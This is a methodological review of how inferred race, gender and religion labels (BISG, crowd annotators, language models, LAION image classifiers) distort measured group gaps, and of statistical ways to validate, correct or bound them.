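The middle column extends the two-group formula to five groups. Each labelled group's average is the average of the true groups' averages, weighted by each true group's share of the labelled group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% white, and their weighted average is $2.08 above the true average for white voters. Of those labelled white, 11% were Black, which helps raise their average to $0.37 above the true white average. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

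With actual premiums, the gap is $3.42, which is 29% too large and twice what mixing alone would produce. The program uses the racial make-up of the ZIP code, and the ZIP code also helps to set the premium. A white voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled "Black" and also has that area's premium, and the same happens in reverse to a Black voter in a mostly white area. The measured gap is therefore partly a difference between expensive and cheap areas.

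The researchers checked this by comparing true and labelled counts in each ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters an area had beyond the number expected from the state average, the program's count of Black voters rose by about 22 too many. (The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this reading.)

Labels still inflated the gap after adjustment for age, gender, and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap between Black and white voters was $1.74 by stated race and $2.27 by label. Such adjusted comparisons are common in discrimination testing. The CFPB relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and Xin and colleagues report that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering similar methods. The premiums compared here are an extreme case, because race can affect them only through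 area, age and gender. A lender's decisions depend on many things that an address does not predict, so the inflation would probably be smaller in lending.

Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing must reduce the overall spread between groups if, for every pair of groups, equally many people are mislabelled in each direction. They call the exchange between Black and white voters comparatively balanced, but the program labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and 82,036 white voters as Black. The condition is not necessary for shrinkage, which the middle column shows for every group even though the condition is not met.

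### Women who take their husband's surname

Labelling people by surname can also produce errors that are correlated with the outcome. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) studied voters in the six US states whose voter files record race. About 13% of Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race. The version of BISG that includes first names correctly labelled 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women. Excluding the women who shared a partner's surname in this way removed about half of that difference.

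North Carolina's files also record some women's earlier surnames. Among Asian women who now shared the surname of a man of another race, the program identified 13.5% as Asian from their current surname and 40.1% from their earlier one. For Hispanic women the figures were 10.9% and 50.6%. Among women whose partner was of the same race, the earlier surname worked no better than the current one, so the new surname probably caused the lower rates.

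This would merely shrink gaps if these women voted like other women of their race, but Dasanaike found that they differ politically. He derived a formula for the resulting bias in an estimate that weights each woman by her probability of belonging to the group:

bias = δ × m(1 − m)(a − b) ÷ [mb + (1 − m)a]

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The program gives these women an average probability b of belonging to their own group, and gives the group's other women an average probability a. The other women's average outcome is higher by δ. The formula omits women of other races whom the program wrongly counts as members of the group.

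Suppose m is 13%, a is 60% and b is 15%. The women with a husband's surname then make up 13% of the group but only 3.6% of the weighted estimate. If the other women are 10 points more likely to be Democrats, the estimated share of Democrats among all Asian women is 0.9 points too high. That error hardly matters for a gap of 50 points, but it is a large part of a gender gap of two or three points.

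In the actual data, the errors nearly doubled the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters, even with a standard statistical correction. For turnout, the errors shrank the gap. When Dasanaike repeated a published national study and adjusted for married surnames, the estimated gender gap in turnout among Asian voters more than tripled. Nobody could have predicted both results from the program's accuracy. In Lebanon, where wives keep their family name but register to vote in their husband's locality, he found that errors come from the address instead.

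### Estimated gaps next to true ones

Dasanaike's study of how well language models infer race from names also compared estimated racial gaps with true ones in Florida and North Carolina. The table shows five of these comparisons. "Higher-income area" means that a voter's postal area has an above-median household income. The correction is BIRDiE, which adjusts BISG estimates on the assumption that the outcome is unrelated to name and place once race is known.

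| Gap with white voters, in points | True | BISG | BISG with BIRDiE | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, registered Democrats, Florida | 53.1 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 38.9 |
| Black, higher-income area, Florida | −28.6 | −12.4 | −40.0 | −24.1 |
| Black, frequent turnout, North Carolina | −2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Asian, registered Democrats, Florida | 6.0 | −8.9 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Asian, higher-income area, Florida | 7.5 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 11.8 |

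BISG reduced the largest gaps by more than half. Dasanaike's summary is that BISG shrinks gaps towards zero. Most of the results for Black voters fit this, but for Asian voters in the table, BISG doubled one gap and reversed another.

The reversal can happen even if errors are unrelated to party, because with three or more groups, mislabelling members of one can reverse the gap between two others. Suppose 30% of the people labelled white are Black and the rest are white. Black voters are 53 points more likely than white voters to be Democrats, so the labelled white group will look about 16 points more Democratic than white voters are. Asian voters are 6 points more Democratic than white voters, but even if all of them were labelled correctly, they would appear about 10 points less Democratic than the labelled white group. If the gap estimates used the study's racially balanced samples, they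 would exaggerate this effect.

BIRDiE cut the average error for party registration from 22.7 points to 5.4. For living in a higher-income area, it cut the error only from 7.2 points to 7.0, often replacing a gap that was too small with one that was too large. The correction's assumption fails for this outcome because where people live affects whether they live in a rich area. Gemini's uncorrected labels had an average error of 2.4 points on this outcome but 10.8 on party registration. The best method therefore depended on the outcome, even though the voters were the same.

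BISG shrank the measured income gap between Black and white voters, while a similar program inflated the gap in insurance premiums, probably because the two studies used addresses at different levels of detail. Dasanaike gave BISG each voter's county, while the insurance study used ZIP codes. A county contains both rich and poor areas, so labels based on it are less closely tied to the income of a voter's immediate neighbourhood, and wrong labels mainly mix the two groups together, which shrinks the gap. The labels were still related to local income. In North Carolina, each additional $10,000 of median income in a Black voter's postal area raised the odds that BISG would label them white by about 18%, compared with about 7% for Gemini.

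Published margins of error give little protection against wrong labels. Dasanaike trained a simple classifier on a language model's labels, used its probabilities to draw each person's race 500 times, and calculated intervals from how much the results varied. The intervals contained the true gap in only 5 of 12 comparisons of turnout and area income, and in none of the 6 comparisons of party registration. For party, the estimates were off by 24.5 points on average, with a standard error of only 1.8. Redrawing the labels shows how uncertain the classifier is about each person, but if it is wrong about a group in the same way every time, all 500 draws share the mistake. The classifier's probabilities had looked well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it made with 80% probability were right, so good calibration did not guarantee a good estimate of a gap.

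Wrong labels can change which group appears to be ahead. Imana and colleagues describe earlier work on Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated racial gaps, but was still useful for finding their direction. The reversals among voters mostly affected small gaps, so the direction is safer to trust when the measured gap is large and no third group has a very different outcome.

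### Equal results for the wrong groups

If an organisation measures a gap using labels that may be wrong, it can adjust its system until the measured gap disappears while the true gap remains. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this with two counterexamples in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. They call the result folklore because they could find no earlier proof.

In terms of people, the first counterexample has 1,000 members each of groups A and B, and a program that scores everyone between 0 and 1. In group A, 800 people score below 0.5 and 200 score above 0.75. In group B, 600 score between 0.5 and 0.75 and 400 score above 0.75. Nobody has recorded the groups, so the organisation labels each person with their most likely group, which is "A" for scores below 0.5 and "B" for all others. These labels are correct for 90% of the 2,000 people.

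The organisation then shifts the scores so that both labelled groups have the same distribution, with half of each in the lower part of the new range.

| True group | Label | Lower half of new scores | Upper half of new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 400 | 400 |
| A | B | 0 | 200 |
| B | B | 600 | 400 |

The measured gap is zero, because 400 of the 800 people labelled A and 600 of the 1,200 labelled B are in the lower half, which is 50% of each. By true group, 40% of A and 60% of B are there, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. This could not happen under the two-group formula, but the formula's assumption fails because all 200 members of A with the wrong label had high scores.

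In the second counterexample, the organisation uses a rule that is fair when applied to people's true groups, but applies it to labels instead. Group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B's from 0.5 to 1. With the true groups, the rule puts half of each group in the upper part of the new range. The labels place everyone who scores above 0.5 in B. This includes half of group A, and the rule lowers these people's scores as it would for members of the higher-scoring group. Only 25% of A reach the upper part, compared with 50% of B.

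These examples prove that a system can treat the labelled groups equally and the true groups unequally. They do not show how often this happens in real systems, or how large the resulting gaps are. It could happen at Meta, which began adjusting the delivery of housing, job and credit advertisements in 2023, after a settlement with the US Department of Justice. Meta uses BISG with a 50% threshold to estimate the racial mix of the people who see these advertisements. Imana and colleagues could not tell whether the system corrects for labelling errors. If it doesn't, and BISG shrinks gaps there as much as in their North Carolina example, a measured gap of 3 points could correspond to a true gap of about 9.

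## How can labels be checked or corrected when the truth is missing?

An auditor who measures a 3-point gap with unreliable labels can estimate the true gap only by finding out how unreliable the labels are. The best evidence comes from asking some users. Without their answers, a researcher can collect people's public statements about themselves, use statistics about whole groups, or compare annotators with one another. These substitutes need stronger assumptions, and when no assumption is credible, the researcher can report only a range.

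### Asking a sample of users

Suppose annotators have labelled 10,000 users as women or men, and a researcher then asks a few hundred of those users for their gender. Those who answer form a validation sample, a subset of records with self-identified labels. The researcher can use it to measure labelling error, including the annotators' recall and their specificity, which is the share of non-members they correctly leave out of the group.

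With these two rates, the researcher can correct the observed share, meaning the share of users labelled as women. It includes the women whom the annotators recognised and the men whom they mistook for women. If p is the true share of women, then

observed share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected share:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

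Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 1% of people have antibodies. If a test detects all of them but also comes out positive for 1% of everyone else, nearly 2% of people will test positive.

In the experiment by Flekova and colleagues, the crowd labelled 53.7% of Twitter users as women, with a recall of 88.3% and a specificity of 83.5%. The corrected share is

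(0.537 + 0.835 − 1) ÷ (0.883 + 0.835 − 1) = 51.8%

The true share was 51.9%, and the difference is due to rounding. The close match only checks the arithmetic, because the error rates came from the same users. The formula is useful when the researcher applies those rates to users whose gender is unknown. For example, on a forum where the same crowd labelled 23.7% of users as women, the corrected share would be 10%.

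The correction applies only to the total, so the researcher still doesn't know which labels are wrong. It also adds uncertainty. If 200 women and 200 men answer the survey, the corrected share for the 10,000 users has a margin of error of about 4.9 percentage points by Rosin and colleagues' variance formula. Labelling a million more users would reduce this only to 4.7, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 answers. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men answered, the margin would be 2.5 points. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery that uses the same correction, warns that the interval can be too wide to be informative if the classifier is weak.

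Correction is hardest for rare groups. If 2% of users belong to a religious minority, annotators with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% label 6.7% of users as members, and the formula returns the correct 2%. But if the researcher estimated the specificity from 200 non-members, the estimate depends on ten mistakes. If the annotators had by chance made six mistakes instead, the corrected share would be 4.3%, and with 14 it would be slightly below zero. Researchers usually replace a negative result with zero. Rosin and colleagues had to do this at one point with data from North Carolina, where fewer people tested positive than the test's estimated false-positive rate alone would produce.

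*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for pregnancies in police reports of road crashes, describes the same problem: when only about one record in a thousand is a true case, "the corrected count becomes meaningless". The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first filter, about 78% of which were true cases. A researcher could similarly start with profiles that contain some sign of a religion, but the estimate would leave out members whose profiles have none.

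The correction works the same way when the annotator is a language model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming that its error rates were the same for these pairs. The false-positive rate of 3.2% was based on three mistakes.

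### When the sample misleads

People who answer a survey about their religion may be easier to label than those who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are Muslim, and 600 of them have names that most annotators recognise as Muslim. The annotators correctly label 90% of those 600 and 30% of the other 400, and they wrongly label 2% of non-Muslims. They label 8.4% of users as Muslim. Correcting for their overall recall of 66% and the 2% false positive rate would give the true share of 10%. But if the only Muslims who answer the survey are those with recognisable names, the researcher will measure a recall of 90% and calculate a corrected share of 7.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 8.4%.

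Weighting the answers by age or region helps only if the people who answer resemble those of the same age and region who don't. Rosin and colleagues make a similar assumption about who takes part in antibody studies. Epidemiologists can usually assume that blood drawn before 2020 contains no antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, but researchers who label religion have no comparable group of people known not to be Muslim.

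Error rates can also change from one population to another. Suppose 30% of the users of a football forum are women. Annotators correctly label 95% of the men but only 60% of the women, because they associate football with men. They will label 21.5% of users as women. A researcher who corrects this figure with the error rates from the Twitter experiment will estimate that 7% of users are women. The validation sample should therefore come from the population under study, and annotators should see the same evidence for people in the sample as for everyone else.

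A researcher who wants to measure a gap between groups also needs the outcome for each person in the validation sample, to check, for example, whether mislabelled women have more readers than other women.

### Collecting self-declarations

Researchers can use fewer resources by searching public posts for statements such as "I am a Muslim woman", as the studies that labelled users' religion on Reddit and Twitter did.

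Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans (2017), in *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, searched a week of tweets for phrases such as "I'm a woman" and "I'm a guy", and found 19,307 profiles. Two annotators examined the full profiles of a random subset and agreed on the gender of 1,456 users. The table shows how often the automatic labels matched theirs.

| Version of the search | Profiles compared | Match with annotators |
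|---|---|---|
| All matching tweets | 1,456 | 80.6% |
| Without retweets, quotations and colons | 1,045 | 88.5% |
| Also reversing labels where the wording implies the opposite | 1,045 | 90.0% |

Many of the mistakes came from people repeating someone else's words, since 31% of the tweets contained "rt" (retweet). The last step dealt with sentences such as "Don't just assume I'm a guy". After filtering, 6,610 of the original profiles remained.

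The 90% may overstate how well the method would do on new tweets. The researchers wrote their rules after inspecting mismatches with the annotators' labels and left out profiles on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators could also have mislabelled a user who had described herself correctly.

Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, collected more than 850,000 declarations of age, gender and party from 2016 to 2020. For gender and age, they searched for tags such as "F27" next to words such as "I" or "my". They removed the roughly 4% of users who contradicted themselves. This rule excludes jokes and shared accounts, but probably also some people who transitioned between posts. In a study of religion, it would exclude converts. The researchers used only two genders because they found too few examples of any other.

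The people who declare an attribute are seldom typical of those who have it. About 403,000 Reddit users stated their gender in the required form, but only about 6,100 stated a party. Age and gender tags are common in some forums, such as those for relationship advice, and rare in others. The share of women in a dataset built from such declarations depends on where and how people declare their gender, so it is not an estimate of the share of women on the platform. Women made up 49% of users in the Reddit data, while about 65% of the tweets in Emmery and colleagues' final dataset came from users labelled female.

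A collection of self-declared labels leaves out people who never post. People who post may still not state an attribute, either out of fear or because everyone around them assumes it, as with being Christian in a church group. If the search looks only for men and women, it also misses people who describe themselves as non-binary. Emmery and colleagues considered this an advantage because it kept people who did not fit the two categories from being mislabelled, but they also suggested searching for non-binary declarations in future.

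Researchers can still check annotators against users' self-declarations, provided they hide the post that contains the answer from the annotators. The measured recall will probably be too high, because people who state their gender openly are likely to leave other clues to it.

For *DADIT*, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) collected tweets from 2.1 million followers of Italian politicians and parties. A list of first names gave a gender for 1.3 million of them, but the program found a stated age or year of birth for only 33,000, or fewer than 2%. To create a test set, annotators checked 1,200 users, and the researchers removed anyone whose gender or age looked wrong to at least one annotator. They describe the labels of the remaining 1,119 as "100% quality" according to two annotators, but no user confirmed a label for the project. Because the researchers removed the apparent mistakes, the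 test set is also of little use for judging how well a classifier handles people whose names or statements are misleading.

### Estimating shares without labelling individuals

Some questions require only a group's share of a population, which can be estimated without a reliable label for each person. This is called quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods. The simplest labels everyone and counts the labels, without correcting for errors. A better method, adjusted classify and count, applies the corrected-share formula, with error rates from a small set of people whose group is known. Another starts with the probability that each person belongs to the group. It averages these probabilities to estimate the group's share, uses that share to revise the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the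 results stop changing.

These methods can work even with labels that are almost useless for individuals. Suppose a program correctly labels 60% of women and 60% of men, and 40% of users are women. It labels 48% of users as women, and the formula recovers the true share: (0.48 − 0.40) ÷ 0.20 = 40%. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the random error by five, so the researcher needs many more users.

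Quantification can also measure gaps between groups. Suppose a network recommends 4,000 of 10,000 profiles to new users. The researcher estimates the share of women separately among the 4,000 recommended profiles and the other 6,000.

| | Profiles | Estimated share of women | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 4,000 | 35% | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Not recommended | 6,000 | 45% | 2,700 | 3,300 |
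| Total | 10,000 | 41% | 4,100 | 5,900 |

The network recommended 34% of women (1,400 of 4,100) and 44% of men (2,600 of 5,900), a gap of about 10 points. Fabris and colleagues train a separate program for each row, using people with known attributes who had the same outcome. If annotators mistake women for men more often when the network has recommended them, the error rates for the first row will reflect this. Using one set of error rates for both rows would then distort the gap.

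The main assumption, which statisticians call prior probability shift, is that the people with known attributes and the population under study differ only in the relative sizes of their groups. The data the program uses must follow the same pattern for women in both populations, and likewise for men. The assumption would fail on the football forum, where women write differently from women on Twitter as a whole.

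Fabris and colleagues also argue that quantification protects privacy, and they demonstrate two methods that estimate gaps precisely but classify individuals poorly. However, many quantification programs contain an ordinary classifier that someone could use to label individuals, so the protection is not automatic.

The results on Reddit were weaker. Cinus and colleagues estimated the share of women in groups of users from the forums they posted in, and their preferred method was off by an average of 11 percentage points. The test groups had roughly the same mix of women and men as all users with declared genders, so guessing 49% for every group would probably have been more accurate. The test therefore gives little reason to trust the method on a group with an unusual mix. The supervised methods also needed at least 1,000 users with known attributes to outperform an older method that needed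 none.

A list of first names can sometimes be enough to check or correct gender labels, without any answers from users. In *Global method for gender profile estimation from distribution of first names*, Antonoyiannakis, Chaté and colleagues (2023) imagine a men-only club with a member called Carol. About 99% of people called Carol are women, but this one must be a man. Using national name statistics to label a group assumes that it has about as many women as men, which is wrong for groups that are mostly men.

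Suppose a group has 20 women and 980 men. Everyone has either a name that is 99% female in the general population or one that is 99% male. About 20 women and 10 men will have a female name. A researcher who adds up each person's probability of being female, based on the general population, will estimate about 39 women, nearly twice the true number.

Antonoyiannakis and colleagues' method instead finds the share of women that best explains the whole list. If 2% of the group are women, about 3% of its members should have a female name, which matches the list. The method then revises the probability for each name. In this group, someone with a "99% female" name has only about a 67% chance of being a woman.

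The method assumes that whatever keeps women out of the group affects them equally regardless of their names. If the group also differs from the general population in age or nationality, some names will be more or less common than expected for reasons unrelated to gender. The researchers compared methods on artificial populations, which may not reproduce these differences. Their method estimates only the numbers of women and men, because no known names are strongly associated with other genders.

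### Learning error rates from disagreements

A researcher who has only the annotators' labels can still use their disagreements to identify which annotators are less reliable. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, which jointly estimates the annotators' error rates and the true category of each person they labelled.

In the invented example below, Ana, Ben and Cai each label the same 1,000 users. The table shows the 500 users whom at least two of them labelled as women. The table for the other 500 would be the same, with "woman" and "man" swapped.

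| Ana | Ben | Cai | Users | Probability of "woman", first round | Probability of "woman", final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | Woman | 220 | 99% | 98% |
| Woman | Woman | Man | 150 | 95% | 96% |
| Woman | Man | Woman | 70 | 74% | 77% |
| Man | Woman | Woman | 60 | 66% | 40% |

The algorithm can start by treating the majority vote as correct. Ana agrees with the majority on 88% of users, Ben on 86% and Cai on 70%, so these are their first estimated accuracies. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each user is a woman. For the users in the last row, the odds are

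(0.86 ÷ 0.14) × (0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.12 ÷ 0.88) = 1.95

or about 66%. Next, it estimates the accuracies again, counting each of those users as 0.66 of a woman and 0.34 of a man. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle, which in this example takes many rounds. The final accuracies are 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cai. The algorithm now trusts Ana more than Ben and Cai together, so it labels the users in the last row as men, against the majority.

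Each annotator's accuracy can be estimated from the disagreements because the three pairs agree at different rates. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of users, Ana and Cai on 58%, and Ben and Cai on 56%. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so accuracies of 90% and 80% give an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the annotators are better than chance and equally accurate for women and men, only accuracies of 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cai match all three rates. The full algorithm estimates recall, specificity and the base rate separately.

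In this example, 90% of the algorithm's labels are correct, compared with 87.6% for the majority vote. The gain depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently, which the crowd workers who guessed gender from tweets clearly did not do.

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 users are women, but 100 of those women tweet mainly about football, and all three annotators judge them exactly as they would judge men. The labels will look the same as those for a group of 400 women and 600 men. The algorithm will therefore estimate that 40% of the users are women and that Ana recognises 90% of them, when the true figures are 50% and 74%. Adding more annotators with the same stereotype would increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer.

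A second source of labels is more useful if it makes different kinds of mistakes from the first. Flekova and colleagues trained a program to predict gender from the words in users' tweets. The program was right for 82.9% of users and crowd workers were right for 85.8%, but combining the two raised accuracy to 87.7%. A third source, such as first names, might help with users whose tweets mislead both people and software. Researchers would still need some users' self-identified gender to find out whether all the sources shared a mistake.

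Dawid–Skene also needs enough labels from each annotator. In the Twitter experiment, half of the workers judged 12 users or fewer, which is too few to estimate their recall and specificity well. The labels alone don't show whether annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit equally well if every estimated label were reversed. Assuming that annotators do better than chance is usually safe for gender, but less so for guessing religion from a face.

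### Reporting a range

Sometimes the available data fit many different values for the gap in outcomes between groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider a researcher with two datasets. One contains outcomes and proxies, such as names or addresses, but no sensitive attribute. The other contains the same proxies and the sensitive attribute, but no outcomes. They prove that unless the proxies perfectly predict either the attribute or the outcome, more than one gap would fit the data, even if both datasets were infinitely large. They then calculate the smallest and largest possible gaps.

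Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and knows their names but not their religion. A survey shows that 95% of people with one set of names are Muslim, compared with 2% of people with other names.

| | Mostly Muslim names | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Muslims among them | 380 | 12 | 392 |
| Approved loans | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| Fewest Muslims the lender could have approved | 220 | 0 | 220 |
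| Most Muslims the lender could have approved | 240 | 12 | 252 |

In the first column, only 20 applicants are not Muslim, so at least 220 of the 240 loans went to Muslims. In the second, anywhere from none to all of the 12 Muslims might have received loans. The lender therefore approved between 56% and 64% of Muslims. The approval rate for everyone else is 82% if the rate for Muslims is 56%, and falls to 77% if the rate for Muslims is 64%, so the gap is between 13 and 26 percentage points. Provided the survey's percentages hold for the applicants, the researcher can be sure that the lender approved a smaller share of Muslims than of other applicants.

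The researcher could reduce the range to a single number by assuming that, among people with the same kind of name, approval is unrelated to religion. The gap would then be 19 points. But Kallus and colleagues caution that such assumptions are often unrealistic, because a few proxies rarely capture every connection between the group and the outcome.

With weak proxies, the range can be too wide to be useful. If 40% of the applicants with each name were Muslim, and the lender approved half of the applicants with each name, the approval rate for Muslims could be anywhere from 83 percentage points below everyone else's to 83 points above it. In a study of mortgage lending, Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for racial gaps when their proxies were location and income. A mild assumption narrowed the range based on income only slightly. The ranges were narrow in their study of doses of warfarin,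 a blood-thinning drug, where they used genetic data that predicted race well. They also provide a way to account for the uncertainty from small samples, which widens the ranges.

A researcher without a second dataset can still show how the result depends on the error rates. Suppose annotators label 10% of users as Muslim, and similar studies suggest a recall of 80% to 95% and a specificity of 96% to 99%. The corrected share is then between 6.6% and 11.4%. The range is more informative than 10% alone, but it would be misleading if the true error rates were outside those limits.

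### What the documentation should state

Other researchers can apply these corrections only if they know how the labels were produced. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) provides a questionnaire for people who publish data from online platforms, adapted from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a template for machine-learning data. Its questions include whether users' characteristics were inferred, who the annotators were, how they were recruited, instructed and paid, how several judgements were combined into one label, and which users were excluded.

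The questionnaire also asks whether the creators tried to validate the labels, but it accepts agreement between annotators as one form of validation. The creators could therefore give a satisfactory answer without anyone having compared the labels with users' own descriptions. For sensitive attributes, the documentation should report agreement and accuracy separately, and list accuracy as "unknown" if no one measured it.

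The table shows what an entry could contain for an invented dataset of perceived gender.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Annotators saw the name, profile photo and biography as they appeared in March 2026, but no posts |
| Question and categories | "What gender would you take this person to be?" Woman, man, non-binary, no impression |
| "Unclear" rate | "No impression" for 12% of users: 5% with a photo of a face and 40% without one |
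| Accuracy | Recall and specificity for each category, from 400 users who answered a survey sent to 2,500 |
| Intended use | Comparing how readers treat people whom they perceive as women and men; unsuitable for counting non-binary users or labelling individuals |

The evidence annotators saw matters because error rates measured with photos don't apply to labels based on names alone. The exact question they were asked shows whether they were recording an impression or guessing how people describe themselves. The "unclear" rate should include users the dataset's creators dropped before publication, with a breakdown by type of profile, because the missing users may belong mostly to one group. Where privacy allows, the creators should also release each annotator's judgements, because nobody can run Dawid–Skene with only the majority label.

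Stating a dataset's intended use cannot prevent other uses. Someone could download it years later to estimate how many women use the platform, so the documentation should warn against this and give the error rates needed for such an estimate.

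## How do annotation choices carry over into trained models?

Researchers can also use the labels to train a model, which then labels people no annotator has seen. The model can assign only the categories on the annotators' form. It also learns some of the annotators' mistakes, and its training data leaves out any records the researchers threw away.

### The same tweets with two sets of labels

Flekova and colleagues measured the effect of annotators' mistakes by training two gender classifiers on the same 260,700 tweets, written by the 2,607 users whom the crowd workers had judged. One classifier used the crowd's majority vote as each user's label, and the other used the gender users stated themselves. The researchers then tested both on more than 11,000 other users whose self-identified gender they knew.

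The classifier trained on self-reports was right for 85.3% of these users, and the one trained on the crowd's labels was right for 83.4%. The difference is small, considering that 14.2% of the crowd's labels were wrong. Many of the wrong labels probably did little harm because they were for users who write in ways more typical of the other gender. A classifier trained on correct labels would misjudge many of these users too.

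The two classifiers differed more in whom they got wrong.

| Source of the labels | Men recognised | Women recognised | Error in the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 84% | 88% | +1.8 points |
| Classifier trained on the crowd's labels | 79% | 87% | +3.3 points |
| Classifier trained on self-reports | 86% | 85% | −0.9 points |

The crowd mistook men for women more often than women for men, and the classifier trained on the crowd's labels exaggerated this imbalance. The classifier missed 21% of men and the crowd missed 16.5%, though this comparison is rough because the crowd judged different users. A second classifier, which differed only in its training labels, missed 14% of men on the same test as the first, so the labels explain the difference between the two classifiers.

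A model can amplify annotation errors because it applies the most common label to all users with the same features. Suppose 100 users post mainly about baking, and 60 are men. Annotators correctly label all 40 women but mistake 20 of the men for women, so 60 of the 100 users are labelled "woman". A simple model that uses only the topic will then label all 100 users "woman", mislabelling all 60 men, three times as many as the annotators did.

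If the annotators had instead mislabelled a random fifth of the bakers, about 12 men and 8 women, "man" would still have been the more common label, with 56 users, and the program would have learned the same rule as from perfect labels. Training can therefore cancel out random mistakes but amplify those that follow a stereotype. Real classifiers weigh thousands of words, so the effect is usually much weaker than in this example.

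A researcher who also tests the program on the annotators' labels will not notice the problem, and would rank this program above one that matches more of the users' own answers. The program that labels every baker a woman matches 60 of the annotators' 100 labels but only 40 of the users' answers. A program trained on self-reports would label every baker a man, matching 60 of the users' answers but only 40 of the annotators' labels.

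That ranking would be right if the program were meant to predict how readers see an author. Flekova and colleagues suggest that perceived labels suit programs that interact with people, but they did not test which of their classifiers better predicted readers' impressions.

### Labelling 200 million people

Models produced the largest set of perceived labels in this field. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that researchers use to train models. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, labelled a sample. Two smaller classifiers, one for gender and one for race, learned from those labels and then labelled everyone.

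| Step | Kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds people in the images | 200 million figures | 77 million with a side shorter than 30 pixels |
| Three models label the gender of 3 million figures | 2.2 million with a unanimous label | 800,000 on which the models disagreed |
| Three models label the race of 7 million figures, 1 million per category | Those on which all three models matched each other and the caption, from 335,004 for "Black" down to 26,809 for "Latino" | All others |
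| Researchers choose training and test images | 25,000 per category | The remaining unanimous cases, at random |

The models labelled gender as "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in the frame) or "unclear". All three so rarely assigned "mixed" to the same image that the researchers filled about a quarter of that category with images that only two of them had labelled "mixed".

To check the results, two people labelled 648 of the images. For race, the kappa between them was 0.654 and the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638, so the classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it measures perceived race, although only two people took part. Girrbach and colleagues note that their way of choosing the images made human agreement higher than in other studies.

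The check cannot show how often the labels match people's identities, because nobody asked the people in the photos. Girrbach and colleagues state that their labels record only appearance, and they share the labels on request for research on bias in datasets and models.

For gender, the classifier and the annotators never confused men with women, but they disagreed when the classifier chose a gender and the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". When most of the person was hidden, the classifier sometimes relied on clothing, much as the people who captioned COCO photos seem to have relied on the setting.

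### What unanimous labels leave out

Keeping only unanimous labels removes many errors, but it also removes people whose appearance leads observers to disagree, and those are the people a classifier most needs to be tested on. The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its test images, but these came from the same selection as the training images. It was 95% accurate on Phase and 90% accurate on FACET, two outside collections with human labels.

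Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to errors in FACET's labels, about 10% of which they think are wrong. Several models disagreed with FACET's annotators at a similar rate, and some of the disputed labels looked odd to them. But models trained on similar web images can make the same mistakes, so this disagreement does not prove that the labels are wrong.

The results for race show more clearly how selecting images can inflate a classifier's scores. Only 2.7% of the images retrieved for "Latino" passed the filter, the lowest rate of any category. Yet on the test images the classifier had 92% precision and 91% recall for Latino people, among its best results. The two human annotators, who saw unfiltered images, often disagreed about who was Latino, white or Middle Eastern. The filter had probably left only people who fit a narrow idea of how Latinos look, which made them easy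 to recognise.

The researchers found candidates by searching captions for words such as "Mexico", and a photo whose caption mentions Mexico may show a tourist from Norway, so the 2.7% does not mean that the models failed to recognise 97% of Latino people. The choice of search words also shaped the categories. For example, the researchers left Afghanistan off every list of countries, so the classifier had few chances to learn which category its creators would put an Afghan in.

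People excluded from training still received labels, because the finished classifiers ran on every figure above the size limit. The final data could therefore label a person "male" or "white" without noting that the three models had disagreed. The researchers kept 16,676 images on which the race models all gave different answers and used them to evaluate the classifier. Publishing such a set with the labels would let others see how a classifier treats difficult cases.

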